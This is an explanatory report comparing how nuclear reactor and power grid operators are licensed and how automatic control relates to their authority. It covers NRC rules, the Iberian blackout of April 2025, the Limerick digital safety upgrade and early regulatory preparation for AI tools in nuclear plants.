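Under Part 55, a single NRC licence can cover two or more facilities, and every facility named in it counts as part of the licensed "facility". An operator licensed for two similar reactors at one site can therefore work on either without applying again.

A shared licence makes sense when the reactors have the same procedures and control room layout. Most of what the operator learns at one applies to the other, and both have the same employer and training programme. The remaining danger is that an operator might follow a habit from one unit that is wrong for its neighbour, or carry out the correct action on the wrong reactor. Training and tests for a shared licence need to concentrate on the differences between the units, because time spent on what they have in common will not reveal such mistakes.

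A company that owns two plants does not have the same freedom. If it transfers an operator to a plant in another state, even one with a nearly identical reactor, the operator has a good argument for a waiver under section 55.47 but still needs a new licence. A licence may also cover only part of the work at a single site. The NRC licenses some senior operators only to supervise fuel handling, not to run the reactor.

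### Canada, Britain and a possible compromise

Canada's system is similar to the American one. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission certifies reactor operators and shift supervisors individually, for a position at a particular plant, and each certification lasts five years. The companies train candidates and give the examinations under the commission's oversight. An operator who moves to another company's plant needs a new certification.

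Canada's nuclear regulator ties an operator's certification to a particular plant, although all of the country's operating power reactors belong to the same heavy-water family, CANDU. This suggests that the regulator considers differences in equipment and procedures important even within one family of reactors.

Britain leaves the decision to the employer. The Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses the site, and a standard condition of the licence requires the company to use only "suitably qualified and experienced" people for work that could affect safety. The company appoints "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise the most important operations, and an operator who changes employer needs a new appointment. Inspectors check the company's arrangements rather than examining each person, but the company must end an appointment if the regulator tells it that the person is unfit.

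In Britain, therefore, employers certify operators for a specific site without a state examination, as they do for grid operators in the EU. In the American and Canadian systems, regulators examine individuals, but the result isn't portable either. The British regulator can also object to a particular person, a safeguard that Articles 58 to 63 of the European guideline lack.

A European air traffic controller holds a licence that other EU countries recognise, but also needs a "unit endorsement" for the particular place and positions where they work. A controller who moves keeps the licence and trains for a new endorsement. NERC's system is somewhat similar, with a portable certificate followed by local task checks, but no outside body has to approve the operator's local competence. European TSOs could move towards the air traffic control model by accepting each other's assessments of electrical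 theory and common EU rules, then testing every newcomer on a simulator of the network they will run.

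## What may automatic control do without an operator's consent?

On the grid, automatic equipment may disconnect lines, generators and customers without anyone's consent, and may adjust power plants' output every few seconds. In an American reactor, automatic equipment may always shut down the chain reaction, but the NRC's older rules keep most other changes in power under a licensed operator's control. Part 53, the NRC's 2026 framework for new plants, relaxes that restriction for reactors that vary their output to meet the grid's needs.

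The difference is partly physical. Stopping a reactor's chain reaction removes most of the heat, so an unnecessary shutdown usually costs money but creates little danger, provided the fuel stays cool. A grid has no equivalent safe state, because disconnecting everyone is the accident operators are trying to prevent. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what the equipment should disconnect and under which conditions.

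### Automatic action on the grid

A protection relay acts once, on a local measurement, and the grid operator learns of the action from an alarm. Automatic generation control (AGC) works continuously, and the operator can suspend it, for example when a faulty meter causes it to send generators the wrong signals.

A remedial action scheme covers a wider area than a relay. It detects a condition that planners specified beforehand and responds automatically by tripping generators, disconnecting customers or rearranging the network. Suppose two lines connect a remote power station to the grid, and each can carry 700 MW. Under the N-1 criterion, the station could normally send only 700 MW, because one line might fail. With a scheme that trips 300 MW of generation as soon as a line is lost, the station can send 1,000 MW, but the grid is then secure against losing a line only if the scheme works.

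NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, PRC-012-2, requires a reliability coordinator to review each scheme before it enters service. Planners must re-evaluate it at least every five years, and its owner must test it periodically. Operators may also have to arm a scheme when flows are high enough to need it, but they have no chance to approve the action it then takes.

The last layer is automatic load shedding, in which relays respond to a large fall in frequency by disconnecting demand in steps until generation can support what remains. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by the Spanish TSO Red Eléctrica, describes the steps in Spain. At 49.5 hertz, relays disconnect pumps that move water uphill at pumped-storage power stations, and at 49.3 hertz they disconnect more of these pumps. At 49 hertz, they start disconnecting industrial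 customers and parts of the local distribution networks.

| Automatic action | What sets it off | What people decide beforehand | What the operator does afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay trip | A fault on a line or other equipment | The relay's settings | Secures the grid against the next failure |
| AGC | A gap between an area's output and its obligations | Which generators take part, and their limits | Supervises it and can suspend it |
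| Remedial action scheme | A failure or overload that planners specified | The condition, the response and sometimes when to arm it | Adjusts generation and prepares for another failure |
| Load shedding | Low frequency or voltage | The thresholds and which customers lose power | Reconnects customers when there is enough generation |
| Reactor shutdown | A measurement crosses a safety limit | The limits | Checks that it worked and keeps the fuel cool |

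People retain authority over all of these actions, but they exercise much of it months or years in advance. The engineers who choose a relay's settings are rarely the operators on shift when it trips. Operators therefore need to know what the equipment will do in a given situation, which is one reason NERC's examination for transmission desks covers protection and control.

### What the NRC reserves for licensed operators

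Three paragraphs in section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations set out the traditional position. Under paragraph (i), a facility licensee may let only licensed operators manipulate the reactor's controls, with exceptions for trainees and a few others. Under paragraph (j), someone without a licence may operate other equipment that may affect reactivity or power, but only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

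Equipment counts as a control if it affects reactivity directly. Moving a control rod does this because the rod absorbs neutrons, whereas a steam valve acts indirectly. In a pressurized-water reactor, opening the valve draws more heat from the cooling water, and the cooler water slows neutrons more effectively, which usually raises reactivity. A technician who needs to test that valve must therefore ask the reactor operator first. Otherwise the operator could see power rising and waste time looking for a fault.

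These paragraphs restrict which people may work the equipment, but they do not ban automatic control. The NRC's own training rules cover failures of automatic systems that affect reactivity, which implies that plants have such systems. An operator can leave a controller to hold the temperature steady and take over manually if it malfunctions. The operator accepts its many small adjustments in advance by choosing to leave it in automatic, much as a grid operator does with AGC.

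Part 53 keeps the rule on who may manipulate the controls but weakens the rule on other equipment. According to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, people may operate such equipment "only while plant conditions are being monitored" by a suitably licensed operator, and the wording no longer mentions consent. An operator monitoring the plant will probably notice the effect of a valve test and can respond, but under this provision alone the technician would not need permission to begin.

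### When the grid asks a reactor to cut its output

Grid operators sometimes have more generation than they can use or transmit, and want a nuclear plant to reduce its output. Changing output to suit the grid is called load following. Gas and hydroelectric plants can often do it in response to signals from automatic generation control (AGC). If a reactor were connected to the same signals, a system outside the plant would change the reactor's power, and that system's operators hold no nuclear licence.

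In 2010 the NRC told the US Department of Energy that grid control systems would not control nuclear plants or connect to their control systems, because licensed operators had to control the plant to ensure nuclear safety. It was replying, in *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Input to DOE Request for Information/RFI*, to the department's request for comments on "smart grid" technology.

The NRC also gave technical reasons. American plants were built to run at constant output, and rapid changes were difficult, especially near the end of a fuel cycle of about 18 months, when the reactor is more complicated to control. The agency recommended research into load following that considered how attackers could manipulate the signals. An operator who receives a strange request by telephone can call back and ask why, but an automatic connection would need some other way to recognise a false signal.

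Section 53.740(f) takes a different approach. It permits load following if at least one of three things can immediately refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation or that the condition of the plant's equipment rules out:

- an automatic protection system, set to act earlier than the limits that the plant otherwise relies on to protect the reactor
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator, which includes the generally licensed operators at plants whose safety does not depend on operator action.

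Because one of the three is enough, a company could satisfy this paragraph without having a person who can refuse each demand in time. The section also suspends the monitoring rule for other equipment during load following. The NRC therefore does not require a person to consent to every change in a reactor's power, and it allows a machine to reject demands instead. It has not given the grid a right to compel the reactor, since the plant keeps the power to refuse.

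The change is only a partial reversal. In 2010 the NRC was describing existing plants designed for constant output, which are still subject to section 50.54. Part 53 applies to new plants, whose designers can allow for frequent changes in power from the start. But the 2010 statement also rested on the principle that nuclear safety requires licensed people to be in control, and Part 53 does not apply that principle to each change in output.

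In a hypothetical example, a new 300 MW nuclear plant can safely change its output by 3 MW a minute. The grid operator first asks for a cut of 60 MW over half an hour, or 2 MW a minute, and the plant's control system carries it out. With the plant now producing 240 MW, the grid operator asks for another 60 MW cut within ten minutes. That would require 6 MW a minute, so the control system rejects the request and holds output steady. The reactor is safe, but the grid operator still has 60 MW too much generation and must quickly find another plant to turn down.

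The grid could be worse off if the plant relied on the first option and its protection system refused the demand by shutting down the reactor. The grid would lose all 240 MW, and according to the NRC's 2010 statement, a plant that trips also starts drawing power equal to about 5% of its capacity, or 15 MW here. The grid operator would lose 255 MW after asking for a cut of 60 MW. Section 53.740(f) treats the three ways of refusing as equally acceptable because it is a reactor safety rule, but a grid company would have good reason to prefer a control system that can refuse a demand and keep the plant running.

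The grid operator also needs to know at once that the plant has refused. NERC's operating standard TOP-001 requires a power plant to follow a grid operator's instruction unless it physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A plant that cannot comply must tell the grid operator. But NERC defines such an instruction as a command from operating personnel, so this reporting duty may not cover an automatic signal rejected by another automatic system. A company connecting a reactor to AGC should probably settle this in its agreement with the grid company.

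Section 53.740(f) also does not require the automated system that refuses demands to be separate from the one that carries them out. If a single controller did both, one bad temperature reading could lead it to accept a demand it should have refused. Part 53's general requirement for independent layers of protection should limit the damage, but only after the first layer meant to catch the mistake had failed.

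### Purdue's test of remote power control

In 2026, researchers remotely and automatically changed the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor under Purdue University's campus in Indiana. Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) puts the reactor's output at roughly that of ten microwave ovens. PUR-1 dates from 1962, and Purdue replaced its analogue controls with digital ones in 2019. Its supervisor, True Miller, says the old instruments showed power to within perhaps 5%, while the new ones show it to a fraction of a watt.

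Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test's design. Researchers from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois linked the PUR-1 reactor in Indiana, high-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud system in Virginia. The cloud connection gave them access to the reactor's "digital twin", a simulation that receives live measurements from it. The system calculated how an auxiliary control rod should move, and the laboratory's data platform sent the instruction to the reactor.

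The team first used a digital control loop to make the adjustments. It then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. The model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The aim was to hold the power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations. Nobody at the site moved a control rod by hand during the demonstration, and the reactor's own safety systems could still override the automatic control.

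Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, had presented plans in March for a closely related project on "semi-autonomous control". The slides show a motor-driven device that moves in the core separately from PUR-1's ordinary control rods. Its remote station uses a nuclear-grade industrial controller with 16 analogue and 32 digital channels. The plans also include training machine-learning models on physics models and live reactor data, and testing several levels of automation.

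The laboratory's announcement contains no figures for how closely the system held the power, how long the test lasted or how much delay the links between the three states added. Purdue's article, published three days earlier, reports that in an earlier study an ML algorithm tested on the digital twin predicted changes in a measure of the reactor's steadiness with 99% accuracy. The article does not cover the control test, and prediction is easier than control.

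The test shows that a learned controller can take part in a closed loop with a real reactor over a long distance, but it is weak evidence about load following at a power plant. The controller held power steady instead of following changing demand, and it moved only an auxiliary rod. PUR-1 also produces so little heat that its operators have a large margin for error. A power plant would need to show what happens when the connection fails halfway through an adjustment, or when the simulation no longer matches the reactor.

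PUR-1 also still needed a licensed operator at the controls whenever it ran, because it holds an NRC licence. Under the older rules, that operator can agree to an experiment in advance and stop it if necessary. Part 53 would allow a company to go further during load following.

### Who may break the rules in an emergency?

Section 50.54(x) lets a facility licensee depart from a licence condition or a technical specification (an operating limit attached to the licence) only if this is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator or someone more senior must approve the action first.

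Suppose a plant's technical specifications limit how quickly operators may cool the reactor, because rapid cooling strains the metal vessel. A leak develops, and the only evident way to protect the fuel is to cool faster. The senior operator on shift can approve this without calling the NRC first. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that a senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may give this approval.

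Part 53 has nearly the same rule, except that at some plants a generally licensed operator, whom the NRC has not examined individually, may approve the departure. Software cannot approve it under either rule. An automated system may refuse a grid demand, but a person must decide to break an operating limit. It is sensible to keep human judgement here, because nobody can foresee every situation in which the limits will be wrong.

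Disconnecting customers, the grid operator's most drastic power, is different because the rules already permit it as a planned measure. NERC requires companies that operate transmission to act to keep their areas reliable, and its emergency standard, EOP-011, requires them to have plans for manual load shedding. These plans must avoid, as far as possible, the circuits used for automatic load shedding. Otherwise an operator might disconnect a district manually and leave the automatic system with less demand to shed a few minutes later. In the EU, a Commission regulation on emergencies and restoration similarly lets TSOs disconnect customers manually to keep an emergency from worsening.

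Operators who have the authority to shed load may not use it. The official American and Canadian investigation of the 2003 blackout concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, before a critical line failed, could have prevented the cascade. The operators did not, partly because they did not understand how serious the situation was. An operator who prevents a blackout by cutting off a city may also find it hard to prove afterwards that the blackout would have happened. The investigators recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines.

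### The half hour before the Iberian blackout

Operators could not have stopped the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 in its final seconds, but they made several important decisions in the half hour before it. A panel of 49 experts from grid companies, regional centres and regulators investigated the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) summarises the panel's conclusions for journalists, and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the 472-page final report in more detail.

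A power plant in Andalusia that would have helped control voltage became unavailable the evening before the blackout. According to Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but concluded in the morning, after a security assessment, that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

Just after noon, voltage and power flows on the grid began to oscillate. The operators followed a protocol that the Spanish and French TSOs had agreed on. The table combines the panel's timeline with Red Eléctrica's account of what its control room did.

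| Time | State of the grid | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 hertz; voltage swung by up to 30 kilovolts | Connected more lines, cut exports to France by 800 MW, set the direct-current link to France to a constant 1,000 MW and disconnected some shunt reactors |
| 12:16 | The oscillation returned and voltage fell again | Disconnected more shunt reactors |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation across the European grid | Connected more lines and ordered further cuts in exports, by 500 MW to France and 545 MW to Portugal |
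| 12:22–12:32 | Oscillations subsided and voltage rose | Began reconnecting shunt reactors and asked for a gas plant in Andalusia to start |

A shunt reactor is a large coil, unrelated to nuclear reactors, that absorbs reactive power and so lowers the voltage. Disconnecting some of them made sense while the oscillations were pulling the voltage down, but it left fewer in service to hold the voltage down later.

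The other measures, connecting extra lines and cutting exports, also raised voltage, because a lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it absorbs. The export cuts fell mainly on solar plants in southern Spain, which had offered the best prices for reducing their output. Under Spanish rules these plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they generated, so reducing their output raised the voltage further.

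The measures damped the oscillations, but EPRI points out that the oscillations kept returning, so the operators had not removed the cause. Red Eléctrica traced the first oscillation to a probable control fault at a solar plant in Badajoz. The operators could not easily have diagnosed that fault within a few minutes, and they had good reason to damp the oscillations first.

They also recognised that they might need more voltage control. The gas plant they selected would take an hour and a half to start, and Red Eléctrica expected it to be ready at 14:00. A second plant, in the north, would have been ready at 15:00. The blackout happened at 12:33. Starting a plant earlier might have helped, but Red Eléctrica says the measurements at noon gave no sign of a blackout.

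That judgement comes from the company whose decisions were under investigation. Its report mainly blames generators that failed to absorb enough reactive power or disconnected when they should have stayed on. The panel confirmed both problems but also found weaknesses in how Spain ran its grid. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left very little margin before generators disconnected to protect themselves. Operators could therefore see a voltage within the permitted range when generators were already close to disconnecting. They also could not see in real time how much reactive power the generators were failing to provide, according to pv magazine's report on the panel's findings.

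### Twenty-seven seconds

At 12:32, voltage began rising quickly. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, and the panel found they did not have time.

The first large disconnection came at 12:32:57, when a transformer near Granada tripped. It had been delivering 355 MW from power plants that were also absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. The local voltage rose from just under 418 kilovolts to 424. Nineteen seconds later, plants producing 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and another 928 MW followed in the next two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so more plants disconnected.

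By 12:33:19, the Iberian grid was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, meaning its generators no longer turned in step with those across the border. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21, and the system collapsed at 12:33:24. Operators had 27 seconds between the Granada trip and the collapse, and about three seconds between the second large disconnection and the loss of synchronism.

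Automatic load shedding worked as designed and made the voltage problem worse. To stop the fall in frequency, it disconnected roughly 2,600 MW of pumps and then began cutting off customers. But removing demand raises voltage, so more generators disconnected. Its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, not a cascade caused by high voltage.

The direct-current link also operated as set. About half an hour earlier, the operators had set it to a constant 1,000 MW to help with the oscillations. It kept exporting that amount to France while Spain was running out of power, until the last moments of the collapse. The setting no longer suited the situation, but nobody had time to change it.

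In the half hour before the collapse, a more skilful team might have reconnected the shunt reactors or asked for the gas plant sooner, although the panel did not try to assign blame. Once the cascade started, the outcome depended on settings that engineers, plant owners and regulators had chosen long before. The panel's simulations suggest that more reactive power reserve could have prevented the cascade, but that more spinning mass would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

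The panel recommended that TSOs control shunt reactors automatically, which would relieve operators of a routine task they cannot always do fast enough. During the oscillations, voltage in parts of Spain swung between about 375 and 410 kilovolts, and a controller that reacted to every swing could keep switching the reactors in and out. Engineers would therefore have to choose how long the controller should wait before acting, and operators would need to know whether it was about to undo a change they had just made.

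## What changes for licensed operators when a reactor's controls go digital?

When a plant replaces its analogue controls with digital ones, reactor operators keep their licences but have to learn new displays, procedures and operating limits. They also supervise equipment that is more automated. The NRC reviews the new design, and the company retrains its operators on a simulator modified to match it.

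The main American example is Limerick, a Pennsylvania plant where Constellation runs two boiling-water reactors. NRC (2026) announced in January that Limerick will be the first operating US plant authorised to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one.

### What Limerick is replacing

In the old design, relays compare signals from the plant's sensors. If enough signals cross their limits, the relays cut power to a circuit and the control rods shoot into the core. Operators follow events on gauges and alarm panels in fixed places, and use switches to start or stop equipment.

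A digital plant protection system will take over the relays' logic, but the sensors will stay. The new system covers reactor shutdown, emergency cooling and the valves that seal off the reactor, among other functions, according to NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026). Screens will replace many of the gauges and switches.

The shutdown logic will also change. The old system has two pairs of channels and acts only if at least one channel in each pair detects a problem. For most of its functions, the new system acts when any two of its four channels detect a problem. It can therefore still act if both channels from a former pair fail to respond. But two false signals from the same former pair, which the old logic would have ignored, can now trigger an unnecessary action.

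Constellation applied for approval in September 2022 and had to resubmit a year later because it had put proprietary information in the public version of the application. The NRC approved it on 2 January 2026. Constellation (2026) put the cost at $167 million and said it would install the digital control rooms during upcoming refuelling outages, but gave no dates.

### The same mistake in every channel

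Engineers usually guard against equipment failure by installing several copies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of four channels fails to respond to one demand in 100, and that any two can shut down the reactor. A shutdown then fails only if at least three channels fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability is about 4 × 0.01³, or four in a million.

Now suppose all four channels run the same program, and a hidden defect stops all of them once in every 10,000 demands. The defect is 25 times as likely to prevent a shutdown as the independent failures are, and a fifth identical channel would not help because it would have the same defect. Regulators call this a common-cause failure. Relays can share a design flaw too, but software is harder to test exhaustively because it can receive so many combinations of inputs.

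Limerick will therefore have a second automatic system on a different digital platform. Schumacher (2024) writes in *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* that its purpose is to diversify the plant's safety functions. The two systems still share the modules that pass their commands to pumps and valves, so a defect in those modules could disable both. The NRC assessed that risk separately.

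Constellation also simulated the accidents in the plant's safety analysis, assuming the main protection software had failed completely. For the more likely events, the radiation release had to be no more than 10% of the dose guideline the NRC uses when approving a reactor site. For rarer accidents, the limit was the full guideline. Where the analysis relied on operators, they had at least ten minutes before they needed to act. A separate analysis covered what would happen if the software started equipment for no reason.

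Operators are part of the defence against a software defect. A dedicated display will gather the readings and controls that should still work if the protection system fails, so that the crew can shut the reactor down safely. Operators have to know how to use this display, even though they may never need it.

### Which tasks move to the machine?

NUREG-0711 is the NRC's general guide for reviewing how companies design control rooms around people. Its 12 elements include function allocation (deciding what people do and what machines do) and task analysis (working out what each job requires of the operator). For Limerick, the NRC relied mainly on a related guide, NUREG-1764, which covers changes to human actions, and also used parts of NUREG-0711. Because the upgrade affects actions that matter for safety, the NRC applied NUREG-1764's most detailed level of review.

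Pressure control is an example of function allocation. When the main steam lines close, steam builds up and pressure in the reactor rises. With the old panel, an operator has to stay in one place to open relief valves, watch the pressure fall, close the valves and repeat. With the new controls, the operator can hand this cycle to an automated aid, watch the result and take over if necessary.

Other aids will hold the water level at a value the operator selects, test certain valves and switch a cooling system between modes. Some jobs will also move into the control room. The NRC saw one that used to require a call to a colleague elsewhere in the plant. The reactor operator could now complete it in minutes instead of hours.

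Constellation told the NRC that operators' roles and crew size would not change. Their formal responsibilities would stay the same, but the task analysis repeatedly found that operators would spend more of their time supervising automation. Operators who no longer work the relief valves by hand during routine training will probably be slower at it when the automation fails. The company can prevent this only by making them practise without the automation.

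The task analysis began with all 970 tasks that operators perform in the control room. The upgrade affected 196 of them, and 89 went into test scenarios. Analysts looked at what information each task requires, how quickly the operator must respond, what else the operator is doing at the time and whom the operator needs to talk to.

When screens replace panels, a reading that was always visible on a gauge may be hidden behind another page. Constellation's designers decided that operators should never need more than two actions to reach a system's display. Five vital measurements, including reactor pressure and water level, will always be visible.

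### What crews did on the simulator

Idaho National Laboratory tested the design with operators in several stages. Its simulator shows the control room on large touchscreens, so designers can rearrange the panels without building anything.

| Stage | What operators used | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | Prototype displays | Two licensed operators talked through nine scenarios, comparing old and new ways of working |
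| Conceptual validation | Displays they could navigate but that did not respond to the plant | Operators and specialists looked for missing information and faulty procedures |
| Preliminary validation | Working displays | A minimum-size crew completed every important action in time in nine scenarios |
| Integrated system validation | Finished displays and procedures | Still to come when the NRC approved the upgrade |

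In the task analysis, a control room supervisor and a reactor operator dealt with simulated events such as a broken feedwater pipe and the accidental closure of the main steam lines. The researchers stopped the simulator whenever the upgrade would change a step, and the operators talked through how they would do that step with the new controls. The operators wanted simple navigation and related displays close together. The exercise also revealed failures for which operators would need extra training.

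*Limerick Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Upgrade Human Factors Engineering Preliminary Validation Report* (Hunton, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2023) documents the preliminary validation, which was closer to an examination. Each scenario had set starting conditions, critical tasks, time limits and pass criteria. The team that used the displays in the test included none of their designers, and NRC staff watched in person.

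The crew met all the criteria despite having little preparation. Having the information in one place helped its members coordinate and saved them from walking between panels. In some trials, automation let operators move through a procedure faster, which prevented further disturbances in the plant. The researchers also surveyed the crew's workload and situation awareness, but used the answers to investigate problems, not to decide whether the crew had passed.

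These results are good evidence that operators can carry out the required actions using the new displays, but weaker evidence about how often crews would fail. If the nine scenarios were independent trials of equal difficulty, nine successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%, at 95% confidence. NRC staff compared what they saw with what they would expect of operators using analogue equipment, and the NRC does not describe a second crew running the same scenarios on the old panels.

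The validation also provides little evidence of how operators recover when automation fails less obviously. If the pressure aid received a false reading and let the true pressure drift, the crew would have to notice the drift, distrust the aid and take over. The NRC's account of the results does not include how quickly a crew would do this. The integrated validation could measure it by making an aid fail without an alarm halfway through a scenario.

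The tests helped find faults in the design. By the time of the preliminary validation report, the project had recorded 319 discrepancies, 26 of them from that validation, and had closed 70. Some discrepancies needed fixing before the system enters service, while others were only possible improvements. The NRC noted that the number of discrepancies does not measure the design's safety, and a long list may just reflect thorough testing.

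The NRC approved the upgrade before the last stage because it used a newer review process that does not require a finished system. This gives a company some certainty before it spends heavily on installation. But the new condition in Limerick's operating licence requires only hardware tests, such as for resistance to earthquakes and electromagnetic interference, before the reactor restarts. The final crew validation is in Constellation's own programme plan, so the NRC will have to check that the company completes it properly.

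### How the upgrade reaches the individual licence

Constellation plans to train all its operators on the new system before installing it in either reactor. The crews in the final validation will take the same training first, so the validation will test the training as well as the screens. After watching the preliminary validation, the team concluded that the new curriculum needed to cover a failure of the protection system itself.

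Operators who already hold a licence do not have to apply for another. NRC rules require the requalification programme to keep them informed of changes to the plant's design, procedures and licence, and they then take the annual operating test on the updated simulator. The company gives most of these tests, so it will also do most of the work of checking that experienced operators have adapted. New candidates will face the digital system in the NRC-approved examination.

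Operators also have to learn new operating limits. If one of the divisions that can shut down the reactor stops working, they will have six hours to put its trip unit into the tripped state, or else they must begin shutting down. Some repair deadlines may also change, because Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026), filed in July, asks the NRC to let the plant calculate them from the current level of risk instead of using fixed ones. Constellation had given up this flexibility for parts of the new system while it finished the design and updated its risk models.

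The July request would take effect within 180 days of the outage in which each reactor receives the new system. If one reactor changes before the other, operators licensed for both will have to work with two sets of controls and limits until the second one changes. During that period, they will be most at risk of following a habit from the wrong unit, and the company will need to keep training people on both the old and new controls.

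All of this depends on the simulator, which Part 55 requires to represent the plant. After an upgrade, it has to reproduce the new screens, the new logic and the new ways the equipment can fail. In April 2026 the NRC proposed updating its guidance on how companies can show that a simulator is good enough. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), published in the Federal Register, would endorse an industry standard approved in 2019. The guidance covers simulators used for operating tests, requalification and the control manipulations that candidates complete before applying.

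Companies could generally use methods other than those in the draft if they met the regulations. The standard was more than six years old when the NRC proposed endorsing it, so official guidance may not keep up with rapid changes in control room technology. A company that updates its simulator only as far as the standard requires could still leave out a new kind of software failure.

The NRC is also revising its approach to training, and in July it published draft guidance for staff who review plants' training programmes, with comments due by 21 August (NRC, 2026). The guidance covers the systems approach to training, which Limerick uses to link the 196 affected tasks to what each operator must learn.

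### Is fixed software a guide to learned software?

Limerick's protection software is deterministic, which means it responds to the same inputs in the same way and within a known time. The NRC checked that the design limits the load on each processor and that the response times do not exceed the plant's existing ones. If a processor in the shutdown system stalls, a watchdog timer trips that processor's part of the system. Constellation's plan for overseeing its supplier traces each requirement from the design documents to the code and then to a test.

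An ML model can meet some of these standards. Engineers can limit how long it takes to run, and it can give the same output for the same input if its developers stop training it. The greater difficulty is that nobody wrote a rule for each output. An operator can learn that a controller opens a valve at a certain pressure and notice when it doesn't. When a model recommends a power reduction based on hundreds of measurements, the operator has no such rule to check it against, and a reviewer can't trace the recommendation to a written requirement.

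Learned software can also fail in ways that Limerick's analysis covers less well. The analysis concentrates on software that fails to act when needed or acts when it should not, but an advisory model could give plausible advice that is slightly wrong for the conditions, without setting off an alarm. Operators would need independent readings to check the advice against, and practice at rejecting it.

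The parts of the Limerick review that depend least on how the software works would transfer best to a learned tool. A company could still list the tasks that the tool changes, test crews on realistic faults and check that they could cope if they lost the tool. Repeating the review each time the developers retrained the model would be harder. The Limerick review took more than three years from the first application, and the designers of that software do not expect its behaviour to change after installation.

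## How are nuclear regulators preparing for AI in plant operation?

The NRC has no rule specific to AI in nuclear plants. It applies its existing rules and is working out what extra guidance companies and reviewers need. It has also published non-binding principles with the Canadian and British regulators. The AI tools now spreading through American plants mainly search documents, so regulators have largely yet to face the hardest questions, which are about machine-learning software that advises operators or moves equipment.

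The NRC also uses AI in its own work. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists uses such as reviewing applications to raise a plant's power and preparing for inspections. Overseeing AI in plants is a separate job, in which the NRC has to judge a tool that a company has chosen and its staff rely on. The agency now uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI" on its web pages. NRC's *Super Intelligence* attributes the change to an executive order of September 2026 and says both terms cover the same technologies.

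### What plants use now

In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available across the American nuclear fleet. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes NIVA's two tools. One answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other searches records of past events by meaning instead of keywords, so an engineer with a sticking valve could find a similar case that another plant described in different words. Atomic Canyon trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents. Three industry organisations helped develop NIVA, and plants piloted it for six months.

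The company's first customer was Diablo Canyon in California. In The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), an executive of PG&E, the plant's owner, said staff there spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures. The software runs on computers at the site, without cloud access, so that internal documents stay there. Its summaries can be wrong, but it does not alter the documents, and workers can still search them as they did before.

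Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum as reporting that nearly all 94 American reactors had been offered AI tools and most had accepted them. The magazine also reports that the language models from Atomic Canyon and its competitor Nuclearn "report to humans" and are not used in plant operations.

These tools are several steps away from controlling a plant. Software can find a document, summarise it, suggest the cause of a fault, recommend an action or carry the action out. NIVA does the first two. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) also reports that a troubleshooting assistant is in development, which would probably do the third. An engineer with a week to investigate a pump can check the assistant's suggestions against the manual and the pump. A reactor operator might have only minutes during a disturbance,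 so using the same assistant there would require much stronger evidence to justify it.

### How the NRC looked for gaps

In June 2023 the NRC began to assess whether its rules were adequate for AI. It examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe methods the agency will normally accept for meeting a regulation, and published the result in October 2024.

The Southwest Research Institute, a contractor, did the analysis. It started with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations, then checked the regulations for conflicts. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the researchers asked three questions about each guide:

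- Could anyone use AI for the work it covers?
- Is the guide flexible enough to allow that?
- Does it give adequate guidance for evaluating the AI?

They found potential gaps in 71 guides, or roughly one in seven. The NRC concluded that its framework was "generally sufficient", though more guidance might help in some areas. Most of the regulations require an action without specifying that a human must do it. They also rarely prescribe how to do a calculation. The exceptions include calculations of emergency core cooling and of how easily metal fractures. The regulations call for physics-based models there, so a company could not simply substitute an ML model trained on past results.

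"Sufficient" therefore mostly means that the rules allow AI. The third question is harder because a guide can be loose enough to permit an ML tool but give reviewers no way to judge whether the tool is good.

### The gaps that affect operators

The researchers sorted the gaps into eight categories, and four of them bear directly on operators and technicians.

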